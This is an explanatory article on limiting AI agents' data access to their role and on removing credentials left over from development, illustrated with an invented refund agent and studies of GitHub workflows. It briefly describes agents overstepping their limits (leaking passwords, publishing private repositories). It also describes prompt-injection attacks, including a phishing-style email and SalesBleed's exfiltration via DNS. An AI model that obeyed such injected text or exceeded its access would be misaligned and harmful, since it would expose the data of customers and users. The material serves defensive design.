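# Limiting an AI agent's data access to its role, and removing access left over from development

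## What an agent can see and what its role requires

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as database queries or email, and reading the results. Most of those tools need a credential, which is a key, token or account that lets its holder use a set of permissions. A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource, such as reading the orders table. Organisations have decided for decades which credentials to issue to employees and ordinary software, a practice called access control. This practice is harder to apply to agents because an agent composes its queries as it works, from a goal stated in plain language, whereas an ordinary program runs queries its programmer wrote, so anyone can read the code and list what it needs.

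The data an agent should see depends on its role mandate, the written statement of what the agent is for, which decisions it may take, and for whom. But the agent can see whatever its credentials allow, and developers often issue those while still building the agent, when broad access saves time.

An agent can have access to far more data than its role requires. In an invented example, a retailer's agent decides refund claims of up to 200 euros, each concerning one customer. Its credential dates from development and lets it read all 40 tables of the company database, which covers 500,000 customers. The role requires only five of those tables: orders, returns, refund policy, payment status and disputed payments. The agent needs the disputed payments table only about twice a year.

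### How data reaches the model

A language model only produces text and cannot access a database directly, so other software must run any query it requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes the process. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with the inputs each tool accepts. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The application runs the operation and sends back the result, and the model then makes another request or gives a final answer.

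Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that a kettle arrived broken. The model requests an order lookup by order number. The retailer's code runs the query under the agent's credential and adds the matching rows to the model's context, which is all the text the model has to work from at that moment. The model then requests the refund policy and continues making requests as needed until it approves or refuses the claim.

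In a simple set-up like this one, the database checks only the credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a valid token proves that a request came from a known program, but not that the request fits the task. The database would allow both a lookup of one broken kettle and a dump of every customer's address. Each new request to the model also includes the earlier messages and results, so a row returned at step two is still in the context at step nine, whether or not the agent still needs it.

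### Why reading matters as much as acting

The retailer's 200-euro limit restricts what the agent can do but not which records it can read, even though reading a record can also have consequences. Surapani and colleagues say that reads need authorisation just as writes do, while acknowledging that the consequences differ.

An agent can repeat what it has read. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys the ways private data gets out of agents, which include final answers, queries, tool arguments, notes saved for later sessions and messages to other agents. A filter on the refund agent's replies would miss a home address that the agent had pasted into a query to an outside courier's tracking service. Reads that look harmless one at a time can also reveal more when combined. Surapani and colleagues describe a personal assistant that combines calendar, location, email and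 contacts, and infers relationships that no single source disclosed.

What an agent reads can also change what it does next. In prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, attributes this to systems that don't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The tool loop is vulnerable because it puts the developer's instructions, the customer's complaint and the database rows into one context as text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack email that outside researchers reported to the company and that worked half the time in testing. The email is written like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring and includes instructions for the assistant to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance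 validation system".

*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports a set of weaknesses in Salesforce's Agentforce agents, known as SalesBleed. Attackers could use prompt injection to reach customer data and then smuggle it out inside DNS requests, the routine lookups that turn web addresses into network addresses. Security researchers have long used the term "confused deputy" for the general pattern, in which someone who lacks authority tricks a program that has it.

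Newer models fall for this much less often. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios they never succeeded. But the refund agent reads free text from strangers all day, and a stranger who fails can file another return. OpenAI advises designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Its example is a support worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects customers to mislead the worker now and then, so its systems cap the refund amount.

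Such limits control an agent's blast radius, meaning how much could be damaged or disclosed if one part of its work were compromised. For the refund agent, the possible disclosure is much larger than the possible financial loss. A malicious note in a return form could cost the retailer 200 euros in an undeserved refund. The same note could also make the agent search the records of 500,000 customers and include what it finds in its reply to whoever filed the claim.

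Information an agent has read stays in its context after the permission to read it is withdrawn, as Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) observe in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. In their design, an agent that has had access to sensitive data therefore counts as exposed to it until the whole context is gone. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, consider wiping the context between tasks. They call this secure but see a significant drawback, since the agent also loses useful things it has learned.

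Wiping data may still leave copies. *ClawMMU* (2026) notes that material derived from a withdrawn source survives in caches, search indexes and checkpoints, where the surrounding software cannot easily find it. It proposes a memory system for agents that keeps a counter on each page of memory and raises it when the owner revokes the page. Anything built on the older count then fails a check the next time the agent tries to use it.

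Preventing an agent from reading data is much easier than removing the data afterward, and asking the model to forget is not enough. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) shows that ChatGPT retains information even after an explicit request to forget it. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants whose memory is shared by several people, ran 2,218 checks in simulated medical, office, education and household settings. No method combined useful answers for authorized people, protection from everyone else and reliable forgetting. The benchmark tests only what the assistant reveals when questioned, so passing it would not prove that the data had been deleted.

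### Least privilege and need to know

The standard principle for limiting access is least privilege, one of eight design principles for protecting stored information that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It states that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accident or error, so the principle applies even when nobody is malicious. They added that when somebody does misuse a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine because fewer hold it.

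Saltzer and Schroeder cited the military rule of need to know as an instance of the same idea. Under that rule, a security clearance does not by itself entitle its holder to everything at that level. Citizendium's *Principle of Least Privilege* gives the example of an invasion in which many officers will lead troops, but only the planners need the exact place and date well in advance. The other officers aren't told, though nobody doubts their loyalty, because the rule treats what people need as a separate question from whether they are trustworthy. The same separation works for agents, so a refund agent that had never misbehaved would still have no use for the other 35 tables.

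"The job" can mean the agent's role, which is deciding refunds, or its current task, which is deciding this refund. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the narrower reading and calls for the minimum access that the current task and context require, with explicit authorisation for anything more, so that an agent does not inherit broad permissions from deployment. Surapani and colleagues also find a role such as "support assistant" too coarse a basis for permissions, because the right permissions vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. Access set by role would give the refund agent five tables and every customer in them, while access set by task would usually give it four tables and only one customer's records.

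Christodorescu and colleagues explain why the narrow reading is hard to apply. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. The permissions an agent needs depend on its task, so they aren't known until someone states the task, and they may change with the next request.

### Granted, reachable and needed access

An agent's access scope is the set of permissions granted to it. Its reachable access is everything it can read or do, including through credentials it finds or tools that have their own credentials. Excess access is any access the agent has but does not need for its role or current task. Any of this access can be standing access, which lasts until someone removes it.

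Parkinson and colleagues illustrate excess access with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. If the user signs in with an older type of access token, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access. Summarising one repository's open issues requires only two read-only tools and access to that repository. With this kind of excess access, an agent reportedly followed a malicious instruction in a public repository, read its user's private repositories and published what it found.

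An agent may be able to reach more data than its listed permissions show. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reported on a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It instead collected settings from the whole machine and leaked live passwords. An agent that reads a password can reach whatever that password opens, and an audit of only the agent's own permissions would miss that access. The refund agent could have a similar problem. If its email tool used a separate account to log in to the entire support mailbox, the agent could reach years of correspondence that appears in none of the 40 tables.

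### Where to narrow access

Surapani and colleagues name five levels at which least privilege has to apply. The right-hand column fills them in for the refund agent.

| Level | What it limits | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the model can choose from | An order lookup, but no general database query |
| Calls | Whether the current step needs the tool | No search of disputed payments on an ordinary claim |
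| Arguments | Which values a call may carry | Only the customer number of the person claiming |
| Data returned | Which rows and fields reach the model | Whether the payment cleared, without card details |
| Sub-agents | What the agent passes to other agents that do part of its work | The text of a complaint to translate, with no database access |

The top level is the easiest to set. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the set of visible tools as the agent's standing authority, so any tool the agent doesn't need is excess access, even if the agent never uses it. But a short list of tools can still expose a lot of data. If the refund agent is cut from 40 tables to five, it can still read what all 500,000 customers bought. Locking the customer number for each claim limits the agent to only one customer's purchases.

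Injected text can change that number if the model writes it, but not if the retailer's code fills it in from the claim. For the same reason, Surapani and colleagues do not count a line in the agent's instructions, such as "look only at this customer's records", as enforcement. A model may not always follow such a line, so enforcement needs a separate control that can refuse the call. The limits also depend on where the data is stored. Databases can restrict access by row and column, but files, as Lahjouji and Colaco note, usually have no such rules, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it.

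### Five ways to decide

Whether the refund agent should keep access to the disputed payments table is harder to decide. Without it, about two customers a year would get a wrong answer or a long wait. But the access would go unused for nearly the whole year, and a prompt injection could exploit it at any time.

There are several approaches to deciding what data an agent can access. One is to derive access from the role mandate before deployment and set a role ceiling, the most access that any agent in that role may ever receive. Another is task-scoped access, which a system grants for one task and withdraws when the task ends. A third is to check the agent's recorded use, remove permissions it hasn't used, and add an access review, a scheduled check in which an owner confirms or removes each permission. A fourth is to deliberately remove a permission and see whether the work suffers. Some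 people would instead leave access broad, because they think nobody can predict what a capable agent will need, and focus on controlling what it does with the data.

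## Why development access stays in production

Organisations often decide what data an agent may access only after deploying it. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 62% of whom agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. By the time the safeguards are set up, the agent already has a credential left over from development.

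### From prototype to launch

In the first week, the refund agent's developer might have a one-page description of the job, a database with 40 tables, and no list of which tables a refund decision draws on. The developer starts by giving the agent access to the orders table. The agent looks up an order but gets an error when it tries to check whether the parcel came back, because returns are in another table. The developer asks the database administrator for access to that table, waits until the next morning and runs the agent again. This time it fails when it tries to look up the payment. After the third access error, the developer asks for read access to everything, and the administrator, who is also tired of the requests, agrees.

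Careful developers can still leave an agent with more access than it needs. Running the agent is the quickest way to find out what it looks up, and if it lacks a table it needs, the work stops at once and the error message names the table. But access to 35 tables it doesn't need causes no errors, so a month of testing can reveal many missing permissions and no surplus ones.

The access an agent needs also changes from one task to the next. Parkinson and colleagues describe how their GitHub coding assistant first summarises a repository's open issues, which takes only read access. The user then asks it to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the task after that may involve another repository. Anyone who limits the token to the first task has to make a new one for the second, while a broad token works for all three.

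Asking a person to approve each extra permission may not limit access much either. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. A developer in the middle of a task has a strong incentive to click yes, and to grant broad approval to avoid being asked again, though the approved requests may all have been reasonable.

Even a developer who wants narrow access may find that the platform doesn't offer it. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs such as testing or publishing code, is a well-studied example. Its jobs are mostly ordinary scripts, not AI agents, but developers configure them in public files called workflows, so researchers can count how many developers narrow their jobs' access. Each job is a series of steps, many of which run code written by outsiders. GitHub gives every job a temporary token, and the developer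 can set the token's permissions for the whole job but not for a single step.

*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) describes a job with three steps. One fetches the code, another lists the files a proposed change touches, and the last comments on the proposal. Only the last step needs permission to write to proposals, but all three get it, so an attacker who took over the file-listing step could approve a malicious change. The developer could put each step in its own job, but jobs don't share files, so the developer would have to pass all data between them explicitly. Giving each step its own token doesn't work, because the system still exposes the job's token to every step.

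The quickest credential to give an agent is the developer's own, because it already exists and works. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) includes comments from Randolph Barr, chief information security officer at the security company Cequence, who advises organisations to check whether each agent has permissions set specifically for it or has inherited its creator's. He says people constantly miss this. GitHub workflows can have the same problem, because a developer can store a personal access token for a workflow to use. Moazen and colleagues point out that such a token is long-lived and covers several repositories, whereas the token GitHub issues for a job covers one repository and expires when the job ends.

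A borrowed credential also causes trouble later. If the refund agent ran on its developer's account, its access would be whatever that person's job required, and it would grow when the person took on new duties. The database log would list the agent's queries under the developer's name, so nobody could easily tell which tables the agent had used. When the developer left the company, closing the account would stop refunds, so the retailer would have a reason to keep a former employee's account open.

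By launch, the agent has passed its tests with the broad credential. Narrowing the credential would mean rerunning the tests, which might still miss a rare case such as a disputed payment that turns up only twice a year. So the team decides to launch now and narrow the access later, when it can see what the agent uses. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security vendor Illumio, describes the same decision in Zorz's article. He says it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful, so organisations plan to lock it down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio benefits if people worry about this, but his account fits the incentives the team faces after launch.

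### Why nobody removes it

Suppose that a year later someone on the retailer's operations team is responsible for the agent and considers removing its access to the 35 tables it doesn't need. The work would take two days and cost 1,000 euros. The change would have a 10% chance of breaking something, which would stop refunds for a while and cost the retailer 20,000 euros. It would also reduce the yearly chance of a serious leak through the agent from 1% to 0.2%, and such a leak would cost 2 million euros. All of these numbers are invented.

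| Effect of removing the tables | Chance | Amount if it happens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Certain | 1,000 euros | 1,000 euros lost, once |
| Refunds stop | 10% | 20,000 euros | 2,000 euros lost, once |
| A leak does not happen | 0.8% a year | 2,000,000 euros | 16,000 euros saved, every year |

The retailer should make the change, which leaves it 13,000 euros better off in the first year and 16,000 euros better off in each later year. The change looks much worse to the owner, who has to make it. In the first year, it is 12.5 times as likely to cause an outage (one chance in ten) as to prevent a leak (one in 125). Everyone will trace an outage to the change, while nobody will ever know if it prevented a leak.

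Whether removing the extra access saves the retailer money depends on the numbers. If access to the extra tables added only a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly risk of a leak, removing it would save 2,000 euros a year. The retailer would be down 1,000 euros after the first year and ahead after the second. The owner would still have the same problem, because it comes from who gets blamed.

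A leak of customer records would bring the owner far more blame than a day without refunds if the blame fell on them. If they took all of it, and a leak were ten times as bad for them as an outage, leaving the tables in place for a year would carry an expected 0.08 outages' worth of blame, against 0.10 for removing them. Over two years, removing them would carry less. But an owner who expects to change jobs within the year would still leave the tables alone, and in practice the blame for a leak would probably spread to the developer who asked for the access, the administrator who granted it and the attacker. Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved an agent's use should own its outcomes, and that an agent without a named owner shouldn't be in production. On these numbers, a named owner would help only if they stayed long enough to answer for a leak.

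Waiting also makes removal harder. Colleagues who remember how the agent works move on, and someone may build a weekly report that uses the same credential because it can already read everything. If the chance of breaking something rose to 30%, the expected cost of an outage would triple to 6,000 euros. Removing the access would still be worthwhile for the retailer but even less attractive to the owner. Removal would have been least disruptive just before launch, when a refused call would have affected one developer and no customers.

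There is little direct evidence on why people leave excess access in place. The closest is a survey in *Action Required* (Kubo, Kanei and colleagues, 2026), which asked 102 developers about five security practices that GitHub recommends, such as fixing outside code to an exact version, but not about setting token permissions. Depending on the practice, between 21.3% and 71.6% of the developers who didn't follow it had never heard of it, while 25.3% mentioned the burden of maintenance. If access is similar, many owners never weigh the risk of an outage from removing it against the risk of a leak from keeping it, because they don't know there is a decision to make.

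Kubo and colleagues also examined 338,812 public repositories. Popular projects were hardly more likely than obscure ones to follow the practices. Projects with recent activity were more likely to follow four of the five, and had more than twice the odds of using a tool that keeps outside code up to date. This may be because people fix security settings when they are already working on a project for another reason. If so, an agent that works well may keep its development access because nobody has another reason to open its settings.

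Excess access is also easy to overlook because the people and programs that hold it never use most of it. Parkinson and colleagues give this as the reason it persists. The refund agent's 35 spare tables cause no errors, slow nothing down and don't appear in its query log.

When an employee joins, moves to another team or resigns, the personnel office has a reason to tell whoever manages accounts, which prompts someone to check the employee's access. An agent has no employment contract or last day to prompt that check. Its job can change when someone edits its instructions, so that the refund agent starts handling exchanges, and the database administrator may never hear of it. If the retailer replaces the agent, it can switch off the old one and forget to cancel its credential. Parkinson and colleagues note that the accounts and roles an agent runs under change slowly, and that organisations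 review them periodically "if at all".

Expiring credentials don't by themselves remove access left over from development. GitHub's token for a workflow expires when the job ends, but each new job gets a token with the same permissions until someone changes the setting.

### How common excess access is

In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) analysed 447,238 GitHub workflows from 213,854 repositories and classed 99.8% of the workflows as over-privileged. At the time, GitHub gave every workflow write access to its repository unless the developer added a permissions field to the workflow file. Only about 900 workflows had this field, and 62% of those set the access to read-only.

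The 99.8% is the share of workflows that kept GitHub's default. The researchers didn't test whether each workflow needed to write, and some surely did. They found repositories by searching for activity by GitHub's automation account, which favours projects whose workflows change something. The permissions field was also new, since GitHub (2021) announced it in April 2021 and the activity the researchers searched ended that July. The finding is still good evidence of how much a default matters. Koishybayev and colleagues compared GitHub with its competitor GitLab. GitLab's automation service couldn't write to a project's code unless the developer set up a key for it, whereas GitHub's could by default.

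In February 2023, GitHub changed the default for workflows to read-only, calling the old default too permissive (GitHub, 2023). The change applied to new enterprises, new independent organisations and new repositories in personal accounts. Existing enterprises, organisations and repositories kept their settings, and a new repository inside an organisation takes on that organisation's setting. A company that joined GitHub in 2020 and never changed the setting could therefore create a repository today whose workflows can write by default. Switching everyone at once would have broken any workflow that relied on write access without declaring it, so GitHub had the refund agent's problem on a much larger scale. When it released a tool in June to recommend narrower permissions, GitHub acknowledged that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they didn't need because of default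 settings (GitHub, 2023).

Most developers still leave the field out. In *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025) found that 71.2% of 382 workflows sampled from active Java, Python and C++ projects set no permissions. The share was 83.3% for C++ and 63.2% for Java. A workflow without the field now gets read-only access in some repositories and write access in others, and the researchers did not record which, so the share that is over-privileged is unknown. More developers may be setting permissions than in 2021, though the two samples are too different to be sure. Where GitHub's change helped, it did so mainly by reducing the default access of workflows that set no permissions.

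Moazen and colleagues applied a much stricter test to 12,915 jobs from popular repositories, which they collected in October 2026 for the current version of their study. They assumed that each job had exactly the permissions its steps collectively needed, and counted a job as over-privileged if any step received a permission that only another step needed. By this measure, 46.3% of jobs were over-privileged. The rest included single-step jobs, which can't fail the test, and jobs the researchers had too little information to judge. Of the 6,175 multi-step jobs they could assess, 97% failed. The test measures the excess that would remain if every developer followed GitHub's advice perfectly, so it can't be used to tell whether developers have become better at limiting permissions since 2022.

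Much of that excess is harmless. Moazen and colleagues ran 39 of the jobs, watched what each step did, and found excess permissions in 38. Some of these only allowed a job to read code in a public repository, which gives an attacker nothing because anyone can read that code. After the researchers set aside three read permissions of this kind, only 14 of the 39 jobs still had an excess. Excess write permissions matter more. In a separate set of 42 over-privileged jobs, the average job gave write access to six steps when one needed it. Moazen and colleagues describe an attack in 2026 in which malicious code running in one step used its job's write permission to publish stolen secrets in the victims' repositories.

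The usual figures for cloud computing in general come from Microsoft, which sells software for managing permissions. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), based on more than 500 risk assessments, found that identities, meaning the accounts of both people and programs, used only 1% of the permissions granted to them. It also found that more than half of all identities were administrator or program accounts with access to everything, and counted over 40,000 different permissions that an identity could receive. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* put the share used at 2% of 51,000 permissions, across 209 million identities that the company's permissions product had found in customers' clouds.

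These figures come from a vendor and cover organisations that had a risk assessment or used the vendor's product, so they may not be typical. The percentage also depends heavily on how cloud providers bundle permissions. An account with a broad role might hold 10,000 permissions, most of them for services its owner has never opened. If it used 100 of them, it would match Microsoft's 1%, even if those 100 covered a demanding job. A permission can also be needed even when it goes unused for a while. The refund agent's role requires access to the disputed payments table, but in most months the agent wouldn't use it. The Microsoft figures support the claim that accounts hold far more permissions than they use, but they don't measure how many an organisation could safely remove.

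*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring need. It studied agent skills, which are bundles of written instructions and scripts that users install so that an agent can do a new kind of task. The study collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and had 68,312 left after removing duplicates and unavailable ones. Its software compared each action in a skill with the skill's stated purpose and flagged 8,328 skills for a closer look. The software then generated requests that a user might plausibly make and checked whether they authorised each suspicious action, and whether the task still succeeded when the skill was run again without that action.

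In 6,590 skills, or 9.6%, at least one action was unauthorised or unnecessary. One of them, "deep-work", tracks and charts periods of concentrated work. When a user asks for the last seven days, it also collects network settings and traces of past commands, and sends the report to an outsider on Telegram. To check the method, Wu and colleagues labelled 200 skills by hand. The software scored 94.53% on F1, which combines the share of bad skills it caught with the share of its flags that were correct.

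The 9.6% is far below the GitHub and Microsoft figures partly because Wu and colleagues counted what skills do, whereas the other figures are based on what accounts are allowed to do. A skill that could open every file on a computer but opened only the right one would pass. The 9.6% also includes skills from both malicious publishers and honest developers who wrote their instructions too broadly, so it doesn't measure how often development access is left over. It does show that an agent can go beyond its user's request during normal use of software that someone else wrote.

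An August 2026 survey by Cequence and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) found that 33% of AI agents inside companies had least-privilege access. The other two-thirds relied on broader standing permissions that were reviewed periodically, rarely or never. Yet 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary. This was a vendor survey, and Alger's article on it gives no sample size.

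One percentage describes agents and the other describes people, so the 6% of respondents who lacked confidence could in principle own most of the over-privileged agents. It is much more likely that many of the confident respondents were wrong, or that they considered broad standing access necessary. Barr says the confidence usually reflects compliance. An organisation has a policy, people go through an approval process, and everyone assumes the result is secure. But it is secure only if the person who created the agent got the permissions right.

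The survey in Zorz's article found a similar gap. 84% of respondents said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Most agreed that limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the lowest share for any option. An owner who hasn't defined this has nothing to compare the agent's credential with, and can't find out which permissions the agent uses without a full record of its actions.

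## Setting access from the role before deployment

An owner can define what an agent may do before the agent has any credentials. Under this approach, the retailer first writes the refund agent's role mandate, then works out which data the mandate requires, and grants access only to that data. The agent starts with no access, and anyone who adds a table has to give a reason.

Setting access from the role before deployment keeps it narrow even if the owner later does nothing. If an agent launches with access to 40 tables and needs only five, the owner has to risk an outage to remove the other 35, and often won't. Mistakes also come to light sooner when access is set first, because most of them will be missing permissions, which cause errors that somebody will report.

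Limits in the database hold even when the model makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. If it could write only to the folders that hold programs, it could not delete the logs, however the insider worded the request.

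A written policy is also short enough for people outside the engineering team to check. If a regulator asks why the refund agent reads payment records, the retailer can point to the decision that depends on them, which is a much better justification than a developer having needed the access for testing.

The idea is older than AI agents. It underlies US health-privacy law and role-based access control, the usual way for large organisations to manage employees' permissions. In July 2026, Microsoft recommended much the same approach for agents. It advised giving each agent its own identity, a named owner and a written statement of "what it is allowed to do and why", then limiting its permissions by resource, data and operation.

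### From 40 tables to five

The retailer's mandate might read: "The agent decides refund claims of up to 200 euros from customers of the shop, on behalf of the customer service department. It passes everything else to a person." The agent can therefore approve a claim, refuse it or pass it on.

The agent's tasks in deciding on a refund are to check that the customer bought the item, returned it if required, and hasn't already been refunded, and that the shop's rules allow a refund. A table belongs in the role if its data could change a decision and the mandate lets the agent decide on those grounds, and five tables meet both conditions.

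- **Orders** shows whether this customer bought the item, when, and for how much.
- **Returns** shows whether the item reached the warehouse and in what condition.
- **Refund policy** gives the time limits and the kinds of goods that don't qualify.
- **Payment status** shows whether the payment cleared, whether the shop has already refunded it, and whether the customer has disputed it with their bank.
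- **Disputed payments** shows how the bank settled a dispute. If the bank has already returned the money, a refund would pay the customer twice.

If the two disputed claims a year arrive at random, a month of testing on real claims has about a 15% chance of including one. A developer who watched the agent work during that month would probably not notice that it needs the disputed payments table. Someone who knows refunds and asks how a customer could be paid twice would probably think of it. A person who knows the job can therefore work from the mandate to find rare needs that they would miss by watching the agent.

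The retailer should deny the agent access to two other tables, even though they look useful. One holds customers' addresses, which are needed for return labels. The warehouse system can print a label from the order number, so the agent can request one without seeing the address. The other holds fraud scores. A high score could well change a decision, but judging who is dishonest isn't part of the agent's mandate, and an agent that had read the score might reveal it while explaining a refusal. If the retailer wants the agent to use fraud scores, it should change the mandate first, so that someone has to approve the new task as well as access to the table. The remaining 33 tables, such as those for staff rotas and supplier contracts, have no bearing on refunds.

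The next step is to choose which operations to allow. The agent needs only read access to the five tables. It also has to pay refunds, through a tool that has its own credential. The agent can reach that credential through the tool, so the policy has to cover it too. The tool makes one payment per claim, of at most 200 euros, and only to the card or account that paid for the order. Someone who tricked the agent into approving a false claim couldn't send the money elsewhere.

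The next step is to limit which rows and fields the agent can read. For orders, returns and payment status, the retailer's code fills in the customer number from the claim, and the database returns only that customer's rows. The disputed payments table is harder to limit because it comes from the bank, which uses its own reference numbers, so the database can't match its rows to customers. The agent has to search by date and amount, then check the cardholder's name. While it can read this table, it can see the name of everyone who has disputed a payment.

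The policy should also list what the agent must never have, even though the database already blocks anything the policy doesn't grant. The next developer who asks for addresses can then see from the list that someone has already considered the request and why they refused it. If the database supports rules that override grants, an exclusion also protects against a later change that gives every program in the company access to customer records. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules for agents, and say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

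Finally, the policy should have an owner and an expiry date. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice, and calls for fresh approval when an agent's workflow changes materially. An expiry date also gives the owner a reason to review an agent that is working well. But if nobody renews the policy, the agent will lose its access and refunds will stop, so the retailer would want a reminder to go out a month before.

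The finished policy fits on one page.

| Item | Refund agent, production |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Decide refund claims of up to 200 euros for customer service; pass everything else to a person |
| Orders | Read item, price and date, for the claiming customer only |
| Returns | Read arrival date and condition, for the claiming customer only |
| Refund policy | Read all of it |
| Payment status | Read whether the payment cleared, was refunded or is disputed, for the claiming customer only |
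| Disputed payments | Read date, amount, cardholder's name and outcome, for all customers |
| Refund tool | One payment per claim, up to 200 euros, to the original card or account |
| Never | Addresses, fraud scores, card numbers, free-form database queries, changes to its own permissions |
| Owner | The head of refunds, by name |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when the mandate changes |

The line for disputed payments stands out because it is the only one that gives access to every customer's personal data. It would have been easy to miss in a list of 40 permitted tables.

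### Roles and purposes

In role-based access control, an organisation assigns permissions to roles and then assigns roles to people or programs. When a new refund clerk arrives, the administrator assigns the clerk role instead of setting permissions for each database table. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes this as the standard method in finance, healthcare and cloud computing, and recommends it for agents.

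Role engineering means deciding which roles should exist and which permissions each should include. One method starts with job functions. The designer asks people what they do, breaks each job into tasks, lists the permissions each task requires, and groups them into roles. Another method looks for common patterns in the permissions people already hold. This is quicker, but it would be a poor way to design the refund agent's role, because the agent already has access to 40 tables and the method would make the developer's shortcut part of the official role.

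Microsoft advises building agents' roles around small units of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", rather than around teams or organisation charts. The retailer's human customer service staff share a role that gives access to addresses, because some of them arrange deliveries. If the refund agent were given the team's role, it would get access to addresses too, along with everything else any colleague needs.

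General-purpose roles can cause the same problem. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it is quick. When the agent later also needs write permission, the team grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role.

Purpose-based access control also checks the purpose of each access against the purpose for which the organisation collected the data, as Lahjouji and Colaco explain. They trace the idea to Hippocratic databases, a proposal to store purpose and consent alongside the data and have the database enforce them.

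Suppose the retailer's marketing team asks the refund agent to end each conversation by recommending a product. The agent would use the orders table, which its role already includes, so a role limit wouldn't stop it. But the retailer collected the order history to fulfil and service orders, so a purpose check would block the query unless customers had also agreed to marketing.

The purpose check can fail if the model supplies the purpose, because injected text can make it supply a different one. If an agent only handles refunds, the retailer can attach that purpose to its credential, so every query counts as refund work regardless of the model's output. An agent with several jobs would need other software to determine which one it was doing.

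### What rules and governments ask for

The "minimum necessary" requirement in the privacy rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) makes organisations write down much of how they derive staff access from job roles. In *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains that the policies of a hospital, insurer or other organisation under the rule must identify which people or classes of people need health information for their jobs, which categories of information they need, and on what conditions. If some of them need whole medical records, the policies must state this explicitly and justify it.

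The organisation doesn't have to review each use. For routine disclosures to outsiders, it can follow a standard protocol that limits what it sends. It must review unusual disclosures one by one against criteria set in advance. This approach also makes sense for agents. The retailer's policy could cover ordinary refund claims, and a person could review any request the policy doesn't cover.

HIPAA's minimum necessary rule doesn't apply when a healthcare provider requests information to treat a patient, and HHS says that hospitals may let doctors and nurses see entire records as needed. So the law doesn't list in advance what a doctor will need to know. Refund decisions are much more predictable than diagnoses, so they are better suited to setting access before deployment.

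The regulation reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *Other Requirements Relating to Uses and Disclosures of Protected Health Information* requires an organisation to identify the "persons or classes of persons" in its workforce who need access. An AI agent isn't a person, but the organisation also has a general duty to limit the use of health information, and that duty presumably still applies when a hospital gives a clerk's work to software.

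*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a control, AC-6, that limits access to what is "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". The control covers users and processes acting on their behalf, and an agent can fairly be described as such a process. NIST applies AC-6 to the development of systems as well as their operation, so a broad development credential falls short of the control before anyone deploys the agent.

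Under one optional addition to AC-6, the organisation reviews privileges at a frequency it chooses and removes any it can no longer justify. Another prevents chosen software from running with more privileges than its users have, because they could otherwise gain the extra privileges through it. The refund agent's users are customers, who have no right to see one another's disputed payments. A retailer that applied the second addition strictly would have to remove the agent's access to the table of disputed payments, or have a separate program look up the dispute and return only the outcome.

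NIST hasn't yet turned these controls into instructions for agents. In October 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* project ("super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI) planned one set of controls for single agents and another for groups of agents, but it listed an outline only for predictive AI. NIST's cybersecurity centre was still collecting comments for *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a related project on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act.

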